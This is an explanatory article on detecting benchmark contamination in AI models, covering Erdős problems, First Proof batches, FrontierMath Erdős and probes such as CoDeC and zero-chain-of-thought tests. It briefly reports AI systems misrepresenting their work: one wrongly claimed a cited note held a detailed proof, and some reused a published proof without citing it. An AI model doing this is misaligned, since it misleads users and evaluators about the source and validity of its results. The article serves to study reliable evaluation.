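### Results that mathematicians accepted as new

Recall can't plausibly explain some results from 2026. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture says that the number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

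The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Specialists would have been very unlikely to respond this way if the argument had already been in their literature.

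Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, which turned out to be false. A model that repeated this view from the literature would have tried to prove the conjecture, even though the techniques for disproving it had also been published.

Bloom had criticized the use of his list as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two other famous problems, #146 and #183, and calls their solution a watershed. His judgment is credible because he also corrected OpenAI's claim in October 2025.

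These results still don't give a success rate. Tao observes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and the announcements often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses the selection problem by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures. Random sampling doesn't remove contamination, though, because someone may have settled a sampled conjecture in a paper the samplers don't know about.

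### First Proof and solved but unpublished problems

Another way to keep solutions out of training data is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten such questions in February 2026. Each came up in the research of one of the 11 authors and had a proof of about five pages or less. The authors posted encrypted answers and made them readable about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one with internet access.

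The authors first tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and excluded any for which a model revealed an existing answer. They also turned off the setting that lets AI companies train on users' conversations. Even so, three of the final ten questions had close connections to material that was already public:

- **Question 1.** The mathematician Martin Hairer had forgotten that a short sketch of a proof was on his personal website. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.
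- **Question 9.** This was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. The best answer came from a model that had instructions not to search the web, so any help from that paper probably came through training. But its proof differed from the contributor's.
- **Question 10.** The model's method was more efficient than the contributor's own. She then searched for it and found the main idea in an existing paper.

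Familiar literature could also mislead the models. On question 3, they often answered a related, already solved problem instead of the one they were given.

OpenAI claimed in *First Proof submissions* that at least five of its model's ten proofs, those for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. Questions 9 and 10 are among the three with closely related published results, and the human proof for question 5 follows the outline of an earlier paper. Questions 4 and 6 are better evidence of new work, because the commentary on them identifies no published result that nearly answers them, and neither of the commercial models solved them in the organizers' tests. However, OpenAI was judging its own model, and it had to withdraw an earlier claim that its answer to question 2 was probably right.

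The second batch, in June, was a formal benchmark. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 expert referees assessed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organizers had screened candidate problems by testing them on models through a service that kept no record of the conversations, and they dropped two after models connected them to existing literature. None of the screening models solved any of the remaining ten.

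At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. One solution to problem 5 took a new approach that impressed the referees. The solution to problem 2 was unpublished, but the mathematician Richard Schwartz had published a proof of a similar result, and the three systems that solved the problem all adapted his proof. Some solutions followed his paper almost line by line and reused its labels *T*, *B*, *D* and *H*. Two of the three systems didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background.

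A system that adapts a published proof to a new setting has done some mathematics, and many research papers do the same with proper credit. The solutions to problem 2 therefore belong in the middle of Tao's spectrum. But someone who knew only that problem 2 was unpublished would have overestimated how much of the argument the systems had to find themselves.

The organizers released solutions for a third batch of problems on October 14. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The first three systems had web search on. Search couldn't have found the unpublished solutions, but it could have found a closely related paper like Schwartz's.

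The scores don't show how much AI improved between June and October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. In the third batch, a wrong solution could lose points while a blank answer scored zero, and Siege left five problems blank.

### FrontierMath Erdős and formal proofs

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody is known to have solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his list in August 2026, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

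Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved problem #1, which dates from 1931, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices and so didn't count. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

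The benchmark assumes that the literature contains no solution to any of these conjectures. This assumption again depends on Bloom's knowledge, which was incomplete in October 2025. An overlooked solution is much less likely this time, because mathematicians have worked on most of these problems for decades and would probably have noticed one. The four zero scores also suggest that no solutions were easy to recall, although a model could remember a proof and fail to write it in Lean.

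Astra disproved #74 in all six attempts and proved #126 in all four. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that each set contains three distinct arguments. A model that had memorized one published proof would more likely have produced the same argument every time. Erdős expected the opposite answer to #74, as he did with the unit distance conjecture.

Other forms of contamination remain. A conjecture may follow from a theorem that nobody has thought to apply to it, as #652 did. The models could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so they didn't need to remember every technique they used. Checking a proof in Lean confirms that it is correct but doesn't show where the idea came from.

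Lean also does not guarantee that a formal statement captures the intended problem. In an earlier project, an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously solved. Bloom chose or reviewed the statements for their own benchmark.

The benchmark also becomes easier to contaminate as models solve its conjectures. Bloom has already written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions for his website, and later models may train on them. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping any conjecture solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

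### Leaks through training, search and the prompt

A model can get an existing answer from its training data, from a search during the test, or from the prompt, which includes any text and files the user provides. A training cutoff limits only the training data, so a model with web access can still find later papers, and a user can still give it unpublished findings. Cutting off network access prevents searches but doesn't remove answers that are already in the training data or the prompt.

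These routes are sometimes hard to tell apart afterward. The systems in First Proof's second batch could download some papers, so they might have found Schwartz's paper during the test or remembered it from training. The organizers published the systems' logs, which may help determine which happened. Even if a log contains no download, the model could have remembered the argument instead of reasoning it out.

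A well-known case in biology involves information in the prompt. In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose research hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why one family of mobile DNA elements occurs in many species of bacteria. These elements spread in virus-like particles, which need a tail to inject their DNA into a new cell. The team had discovered, but not yet published, that the elements take tails from different viruses and can therefore enter different species. After two days, the system's top hypothesis matched this finding.

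*New Scientist* later reported that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, which already described how these elements take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

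The co-scientist therefore reached a correct hypothesis without recalling the finished answer. But it started with a large part of that answer, and it knew from the question that the elements somehow reached many species. The remaining step was to drop an assumption that had held the researchers back. The system may have seen that the assumption was unnecessary, or it may never have considered it. Either would have produced the same hypothesis, and neither shows that it could have identified the mechanism without the 2023 paper.

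A dispute in September 2026 raised the same issue with findings that may not have been public. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, checking the published literature would not have shown how much of the discovery was Claude's.

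Information leaked in a prompt can also end up in training data if a company later trains on the conversation. To prevent this, the First Proof organizers turned off data sharing for the first batch and used a service that kept no records for the second. When they invited the public to try a few extra problems in June 2026, they asked participants for a complete transcript with full details of any human involvement.

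## Testing a model directly for remembered material

Finding an answer in the literature shows that a model could have recalled it, but not that it did. Researchers can look for recall more directly by probing the model. Some probes require only prompts, so outsiders can run them on commercial systems. Others need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, which companies often don't reveal.

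### Withholding the data

The simplest probe is to remove information needed to work out the answer and check whether the model still gets it right. One example is the test in which Qwen2.5 completed partial MATH-500 problems.

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used such a probe to check their own experiment. They gave an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 the data from 180 published studies and asked it to test one claim from each. They measured each effect size as Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. The agent produced usable estimates for 169 studies, and 24% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the published value.

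The agent also received each paper, with instructions not to copy its numbers. When it received only the abstract, 22% of its estimates still fell within 0.05, so it did not depend on seeing the full paper. But the papers came out between 2009 and 2018, and it might have remembered their results. To test this, the researchers ran a separate probe:

1. They gave the model the paper's reference and the claim, without the data.
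2. They asked whether it knew the paper and, if so, what the paper found, including the test statistic and sample size. The prompt told it not to guess and to write "unknown" where necessary.
3. They compared the recalled effect size with the published one.
4. They flagged the study if the two were within 0.05 of each other.

The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value.

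A single match would have been weak evidence of recall. If published effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 would fall within 0.05 of the right value 10% of the time. Matches for a third of the papers would be hard to explain without recall, because nobody can calculate an exact effect size from a claim alone.

The negative result is also limited because the probe detects only precise recall. For a simple comparison of two groups, the effect size is *d* = 2*t*/√*f*, where *t* is the test statistic and *f* is the degrees of freedom, a number slightly smaller than the sample size. If a paper reported *t* = 2.5 with *f* = 100, its effect size is 0.50. A model that remembered *t* as 2.2 would get 0.44, and the probe would not flag it. The probe would also miss a model that remembered only that the effect was positive and moderate, although that memory could help the model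 choose an analysis that gives the published result.

Telling the model not to guess prevents lucky matches but may also suppress uncertain memories. With the even spread described above, guessing 0.5 for all 14 papers would produce five or six matches within 0.20. The model had none, so it probably gave a usable number for only a few of the papers. The published results also cover only Claude Opus 4.7. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 came within 0.05 more often than Opus did (34% and 31% of studies).

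Holtdirk and colleagues also read the agent's reasoning for signs of copying and found none. The probe makes it unlikely that the agent recited the published numbers, but they acknowledge that a model that can't state an effect size may still have learned from the paper how to interpret the claim or write the analysis.

Asking a model to complete half-finished questions has a different weakness, because the result depends on the exact wording. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose training questions the model's developer is known to have used. Given the first 40% of a question and 16 attempts, the model reached the right answer for 40% of the original questions but only 18% of reworded ones. A model that had trained on reworded questions would probably do about as badly on the originals,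 so the test would miss the leak.

### How far a result should change one's mind

The value of a probe depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of recalled answers that the probe flags. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model recalled any given answer, and the probe has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 answers, the expected results are:

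| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not recalled | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The probe flags 250 answers, of which 180 are recalled, so a positive result raises the probability of recall from 30% to 72%. Of the 750 answers it doesn't flag, 120 are recalled, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 16%. Because the probe misses two-fifths of the recalled answers, a negative result isn't very reassuring.

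A second negative result from a different probe with the same error rates would reduce the 16% to about 8%, but only if the two probes make their mistakes independently. Often they make the same mistakes. For example, a completion test and a test based on the probability of the original wording can both miss a reworded leak, so the second negative result adds little evidence to the first.

These rates are only an illustration. To measure sensitivity, researchers need answers they know the model recalled, and they rarely have any for commercial models. For instance, nobody knows what share of remembered papers the effect-size probe would have caught.

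### Suppressing the chain of thought

Recall is hard to see in a model that reasons well, because it can work out the answers it doesn't remember. Lan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, it solved 95.8% of GSM8K questions from its training data and 96.2% of similar questions with new wording and numbers. You couldn't tell from those scores that it had seen the original questions.

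Their zero-chain-of-thought probe makes the model answer immediately, on the theory that a remembered answer needs no working:

1. Choose test questions that normally take several steps.
2. Make the model give its final answer without writing any reasoning. With an open-weight model, the tester can write the opening of the response, so that the only thing left to add is the answer. With most commercial models, the tester has to rely on an instruction.
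3. Write a control question for each original, with the same logical structure but new wording and different numbers of about the same size.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the originals and the controls.

One original question describes a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The control describes a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. Memorizing the answer to the first question doesn't help a model answer the second.

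The controls are necessary because a model can also answer an easy question correctly without written reasoning, even if it has not memorized the answer. The book problem takes one multiplication and one division, which a model may do internally before it produces the first token of its answer. The DNA question is easier still, because its one-word answer follows once a solver notices that water releases DNA from the column.

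The table shows the percentage of questions that two mathematics models answered correctly without written reasoning. GSM1K is a newer set of questions in the style of GSM8K and was published after both models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Control, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K (in training data) | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH (in training data) | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
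| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K (in training data) | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH (in training data) | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K (too new) | 16.0 | – | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K (too new) | 23.5 | – | 22.0 |

Both models did clearly better on the leaked originals than on the controls, but neither showed this advantage on GSM1K. After rewording, they kept most of the advantage on GSM8K and more than half of it on MATH. The probe can therefore detect some leaks that a completion test would miss.

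However, it provides evidence about a set of questions as a whole and very little about any one of them. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 33.4% of the GSM8K controls and 45.8% of the originals. If it would have answered the originals at the control rate without help from memory, about 73% of its correct answers on the originals didn't depend on memory. A correct answer without written reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on memory for that particular question.

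Lan and colleagues convert the gap between originals and controls into a score called Contamination Confidence. They start from the *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no advantage on the originals. For *p* below about 0.37, they calculate

*B* = 1/(−*e* · *p* · ln *p*) and *C* = *B*/(*B* + 1),

where *B* is an upper limit on how strongly the result favors contamination and *C* is the final score. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives *B* = 2.5 and *C* = 0.71, while 0.01 gives *C* = 0.89.

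The score assumes a 50% chance of contamination before the test. With the 30% starting point used earlier, a *p*-value of 0.05 would support a probability of at most 51%. The score also can't fall below 0.5, even when a model does worse on the originals than on the controls, as DeepSeek-Math did on GSM1K. The gap in accuracy is a better guide to the severity of contamination. Lan and colleagues say that the score measures severity, but with enough questions even a tiny gap pushes it close to 1.

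Even the gap between scores on the original questions and their controls may understate the effect of a leak. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Without written reasoning, the model then answered 26.1% of the leaked questions and 17.5% of their controls, compared with 13.8% and 12.3% for the half it had not seen. If the two halves were equally hard, the higher score on the leaked half's controls means the model had also learned something that worked with new numbers, which the gap does not measure.

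This is a serious limitation for knowledge-lean tasks, where the leaked material is often a method, as with the Tower of Hanoi. A remembered method also works with new numbers, so changing them creates no gap in performance. A negative result means the model has no special advantage with the original numbers, but it may still have recalled the decisive step.

The probe's results are also less certain with commercial models. Lan and colleagues report that their instruction to give only the final answer worked consistently, but they expect it to become less effective as companies train models to reason step by step. A model that reasons in a hidden stage before responding could follow the instruction and still work through the problem.

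### Correct answers without a valid derivation

A correct answer with faulty or missing working does not have to come from memory, though people sometimes take it as a sign of recall. Suppose a problem asks for the whole number *x* that satisfies *x*³ + 2*x* = 33. A solver can try 1, 2 and 3, which give 3, 12 and 33, and so find the answer without deriving it or remembering anything about the problem.

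Competition problems can often be answered without a proof. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can sometimes find one by testing cases, spotting a pattern in small examples, or guessing a number and checking that it fits the conditions. If the model then writes an unconvincing proof, its score overstates its ability to write proofs, but the cause isn't contamination. Asking for only the answer can't distinguish these methods from recall if the search is short enough for the model to do without writing out any steps.

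### Measuring how predictable a text is

If an outsider can see token probabilities, another approach is to check whether the model finds a text unusually predictable. The basic measure is the loss. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gives to token *t* after reading the earlier ones, the loss is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means the model predicts the text perfectly.

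A low perplexity doesn't prove recall, because some texts are easy to predict. A page that repeats the same safety warning 20 times will have a low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. The zlib ratio is meant to correct for this with an ordinary file-compression program. A common form is *L*/*b*, where *b* is the size of the text after compression. The repeated warning compresses to almost nothing, which raises the ratio and makes the page less suspicious. A text is more suspicious if the model predicts it well but the compression program can't shrink it much. The BrainBench study, which tested whether models could tell real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones, used this ratio to check for memorized text.

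Min-K% looks only at the tokens the model found hardest to predict. It takes the *K*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

Min-K% = (1/*m*) · Σ log *p*ₜ, summed over the *m* least likely tokens.

New text usually contains a few words or numbers that a model predicts poorly, but if the model has memorized the text, it predicts even these well. For example, a ten-token instruction from a DNA protocol might contain eight ordinary words, which the model gives a probability of 0.9 each, plus an exact volume and a product name. The model might give these last two tokens a probability of 0.02 each if the protocol is new to it, and 0.6 each if it has memorized the protocol. The loss is then 0.87 for the new text and 0.19 for the memorized one. Min-20%, which uses only those two tokens, gives −3.9 and −0.5, a much wider gap.

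Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested these methods on 13 models whose training data is public. They measured how well each method separates datasets the model had trained on from datasets published later. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a method rates a random training dataset as more contaminated than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The loss scored 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and the zlib ratio 89.6%. All three did worse on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at 66% to 78%.

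A related method compares the probability a model assigns to each original question with the probabilities it assigns to altered copies. A benchmark counts as contaminated if the original wording is clearly more probable for more than 85% of the questions. When Lan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math, the figure was 73% for MATH and 42% for GSM8K, so the method missed both leaks. On reworded questions the figures fell to 19% and 6%. A lower threshold might have detected the original versions, but no sensible threshold would have detected the reworded ones.

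These methods also look for memory of a text, which may not be what a tester needs to know. A low loss on a published protocol suggests that the model has seen the protocol or something very similar, but doesn't show that the model used the protocol to answer a new question based on it.

### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues proposed a different probe, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which relies on language models' ability to learn from examples in their prompt. Putting a few questions from an unfamiliar test in the prompt usually makes the next one easier to predict, because the model picks up the style and format. If the model has already memorized the test, it learns little from the examples, and they may interfere with its recall.

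The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the average log probability of the tokens in one item.
2. Place another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure the first item again, ignoring its first ten tokens.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. A negative result means that the extra item made the model less confident.
4. Repeat for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items with a negative result.

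Suppose a test has five protocol questions and the changes in average log probability are +0.3, +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.1. Two of the five are negative, so the score is 40%. The researchers used 1,000 items per dataset and repeated the comparison with five random choices of the extra item. They found that 100 items were enough for a stable score.

They regard a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because a model can score as high as 60% on a very diverse dataset it has never seen. If one model scores 75% on a test and similar models score 20%, the difference is suspicious even though 75% is below the 80% threshold.

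CoDeC distinguished datasets the 13 models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. However, most of the training datasets were broad collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so a method that detected the type of text could also have separated them. Fine-tuning gave clearer evidence that exposure to a dataset raises its score. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets that included unseen ones, the scores rose above 90% each time.

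A high CoDeC score doesn't show that the model memorized particular items. Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, also gave high scores for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. OLMo's scores for its training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of training, before the model could have seen most of the items, and then changed little. CoDeC seems to detect mainly familiarity with a kind of text, and Zawalski and colleagues accept that closely related training data can produce a high score.

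For a scientific test, this means a positive result may come from practice on similar questions. The result is still worth knowing, because such practice can also inflate scores. A negative result is harder to use when the questions are new but their source documents are old. A model may benefit from an example because the style of the questions is unfamiliar, yet still remember every protocol they are based on.

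Formatting can also distort the probe's score. If the tester adds labels such as "Question:" that were not in the training text, the example helps the model adjust to the new format, and the score falls even for leaked data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the opposite problem and scores above 99% on every dataset. The model is so heavily trained for conversation that it predicts the end of an ordinary text and the start of a reply, and extra context makes this worse.

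The largest models generally had very low CoDeC scores. Zawalski and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely more on general knowledge and less on memorization. But large models are better at learning from examples in the prompt, which lowers the score regardless of what they have memorized. Bordt and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from leaked questions. A low CoDeC score for a very large model is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't recalling answers.

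### Detection after further training

Most of these methods assume that a model behaves differently on questions it has seen than on questions it hasn't. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for models that write long chains of thought. They fine-tuned models on a random half of the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks, together with solutions written by a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison.

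The leak raised the average score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters by 8.8 points, from 38.4% for a version trained without it to 47.2%. The gain for a Llama 3.1 model was 7.4 points.

The researchers applied ten detectors to the contaminated Qwen model. Because outsiders normally don't have the solutions used in training, the detectors examined answers the model generated. AUC again measures how well they told the leaked questions from the others. Several detectors were close to guessing from the start, including the zlib ratio at 53%. The loss and Min-K% each reached about 75%. The best detector reached 89%, but it assumes access to the distribution of the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

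After further training on clean problems, the AUC of both the loss and Min-K% fell to about 61%, and that of the best detector fell to 80%. More of this training weakened detection further. The model still benefited from the leak, scoring 5.0 points higher than an uncontaminated model given the same further training. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after further training with the uncontaminated model before it. On the fairer comparison, where both models received the further training, some of the original gain disappeared.

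The detectors did even worse when the leak came at the end of training in models that could already reason well. The leak raised the models' scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points, depending on the model, but almost all the detectors were near 50%. Even the best averaged only about 60%.

In these models, the probability of the generated answers rose by a similar amount for leaked and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned ways of reasoning that applied to similar problems, instead of memorizing particular solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues saw the same pattern in test scores when training on half of a set of murder mysteries helped just as much with the other half. In both cases, a detector that compares leaked questions with unseen ones would find little difference, even though the leak has made the whole test less informative.

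These findings give testers less reason to trust a negative result. If further training cut a probe's sensitivity from 60% to 10% while its specificity stayed at 90%, the probe would flag 10% of recalled answers and 10% of all others. A tester who put the chance of recall at 30% beforehand would still put it at 30% after a negative result.

Wang and colleagues did not test CoDeC or the zero-chain-of-thought probe. Lan and colleagues' contaminated models had also been through a second stage of training, and their probe still detected the leak. But its task was easier because it measured an average difference across more than a thousand questions, which can be obvious even when the difference is too small to identify any one leaked question. The ten detectors had to classify questions one at a time.

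## Comparing scores across dates and rewordings

Testers often infer recall by comparing a model's scores on two groups of questions, one that the model could have memorized and one that it couldn't. Some compare questions published before and after the model's training cutoff, and others compare original questions with reworded copies. Attributing the difference in scores to recall is justified only if the two groups don't differ in any other way.

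### Before and after the training cutoff

Testers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff without access to its training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used the known cutoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to separate benchmark problems the models had probably seen from those they probably hadn't. If a model does worse on the newer problems, testers usually conclude that the older ones were in its training data.

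Let *c*₁ be the share of older questions that a model would answer correctly without recall, *c*₂ the same share for newer questions, and *r* the amount that recall adds to the score on the older ones. After the cutoff, the score changes by

(*c*₂ − *c*₁) − *r*.

The drop equals *r* only if the older and newer questions are equally hard. If recall adds 3 points and the newer questions are 3 points easier, the score stays the same and the leak goes unnoticed. If the newer questions are 3 points harder, the score drops even without a leak.

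The tester also needs the right cutoff date. If the training data ended later than the tester believes, it contains some of the "new" questions, and if it ended earlier, it lacks some of the "old" ones. Both mistakes make the effect of recall look smaller. A question's date can also mislead, because its answer may come from an older text. A leaked question affects the score only if the model's memory of it changes the answer, and *Excess Separability* (2026) cites research showing that models can store test items without using them.

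Dates are less of a problem for forecasting questions, because nobody can publish the outcome of an event before it happens. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Some of these gaps are very uncertain. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 55.6% of 27 older questions correctly and 39.8% of 181 newer ones, a gap of 16 points with a standard error of about 10. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that questions a model has seen may also differ from unseen ones in difficulty, format and popularity.

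Another option is to give the same benchmark to models with cutoffs before and after its release. The questions are identical, but the newer models are also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine benchmarks no model was old enough to serve as an uncontaminated comparison. Among 69 other models, the few that were old enough were also weak. The estimated effect of exposure to GSM8K was positive (+1.724) when the researchers weighted all questions equally and negative (−0.777) when they gave more weight to the more precise estimates.

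Combining the two designs would help separate recall from changes in difficulty. Suppose model A has a cutoff of January 2024 and model B of December 2024, and both answer questions from the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Only B's training data could include the 2024 questions. If A's score rises by 4 points between the two sets, the later questions are probably easier. If B's score rises by only 1 point, recall probably added about 3 points to its 2024 score. This estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

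### Generated questions in *Test of Time*

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that the result of a cutoff comparison can depend on how testers write the questions. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions that have a single answer and take more than five steps to solve. After filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

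One question concerns sequences of numbers that never change direction and stay between −*K* and *K*. The solver must find how far along such a sequence to look to be sure of finding a position *n* from which the sequence moves by less than *ε* over the next *g*(*n*) terms. The solver can start at position 0 and check the next *g*(0) terms. If the sequence moves by *ε* or more, the solver jumps to the end of that stretch and checks again. The sequence can move at most 2*K* in total, so at most 2*K*/*ε* stretches can fail. The answer is the position reached after 2*K*/*ε* jumps, with 2*K*/*ε* rounded up to a whole number. If *K* is 1, *ε* is 0.5 and *g*(*n*) is always 10, the answer is position 40, reached after four jumps of 10.

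A solver can therefore work out the answer from the question. But a model could also have remembered it, since the theorem in the source paper gives the same formula.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, two from each of four families. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after its cutoff, in percentage points. The last column gives results for a second type of question, made by deleting words from the papers' abstracts.

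| Model | Cutoff | Generated questions, mathematics | Generated questions, physics | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
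| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 | – |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |

On the generated questions, accuracy averaged 2.19 points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results as independent. The models all answered the same questions, so a batch of easy questions late in the period would have helped every model. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics, and all eight models improved in physics, as one would expect if the later physics questions were easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones. A shift toward easier questions could hide a few points of recall.

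For the cloze questions, they removed five meaningful terms from each of 400 abstracts, and an AI judge compared the models' answers with the missing terms. All three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from after their cutoffs. They also made cloze questions from the papers behind RealMath, an earlier set of generated questions that had shown no decline either. On these, scores fell by 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

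The smaller drops are weak evidence because, with about 2,000 blanks, the difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points even if the blanks are independent. Llama 4 Scout improved slightly on one measure of word overlap. The RealMath results are clearer, but they don't have to come from memory of particular abstracts. Training on many papers from 2023 exposes a model to that year's topics and vocabulary, which makes it easier for the model to fill in a missing term in an abstract that wasn't in its training data.

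### Why the decline might disappear

*Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used the same 1,643 questions to argue that generating multi-step questions from papers makes a test resistant to contamination. The 2026 version makes the more cautious claim that the missing decline does not rule out contamination. Transforming the material may have prevented recall, or the models may still have benefited from the papers in a way the cutoff comparison couldn't detect.

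An experiment with programming problems seems to support the first explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems that the benchmark LiveCodeBench collected after their cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems with new names, settings and values, but keep the solution method. The changes were light, such as replacing parentheses with square brackets. On the rewritten problems, neither model showed a clear decline after its cutoff.

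If rewriting prevented recall without changing the difficulty, scores on the older problems should have fallen to the level of the newer ones, while scores on the newer problems stayed the same. But the gap could also close because rewriting made the newer problems easier, so its size alone doesn't show whether rewriting prevented recall. Zhang and colleagues present these results only in a graph, without exact scores.

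They also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a model's answer. For a training document *z*, the score is approximately

−∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *f* is the log probability of the answer, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the document. The gradient ∇ measures how each quantity responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The matrix *G* adjusts for how sensitive the model is to different parameter changes, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A document scores high if training on it changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely.

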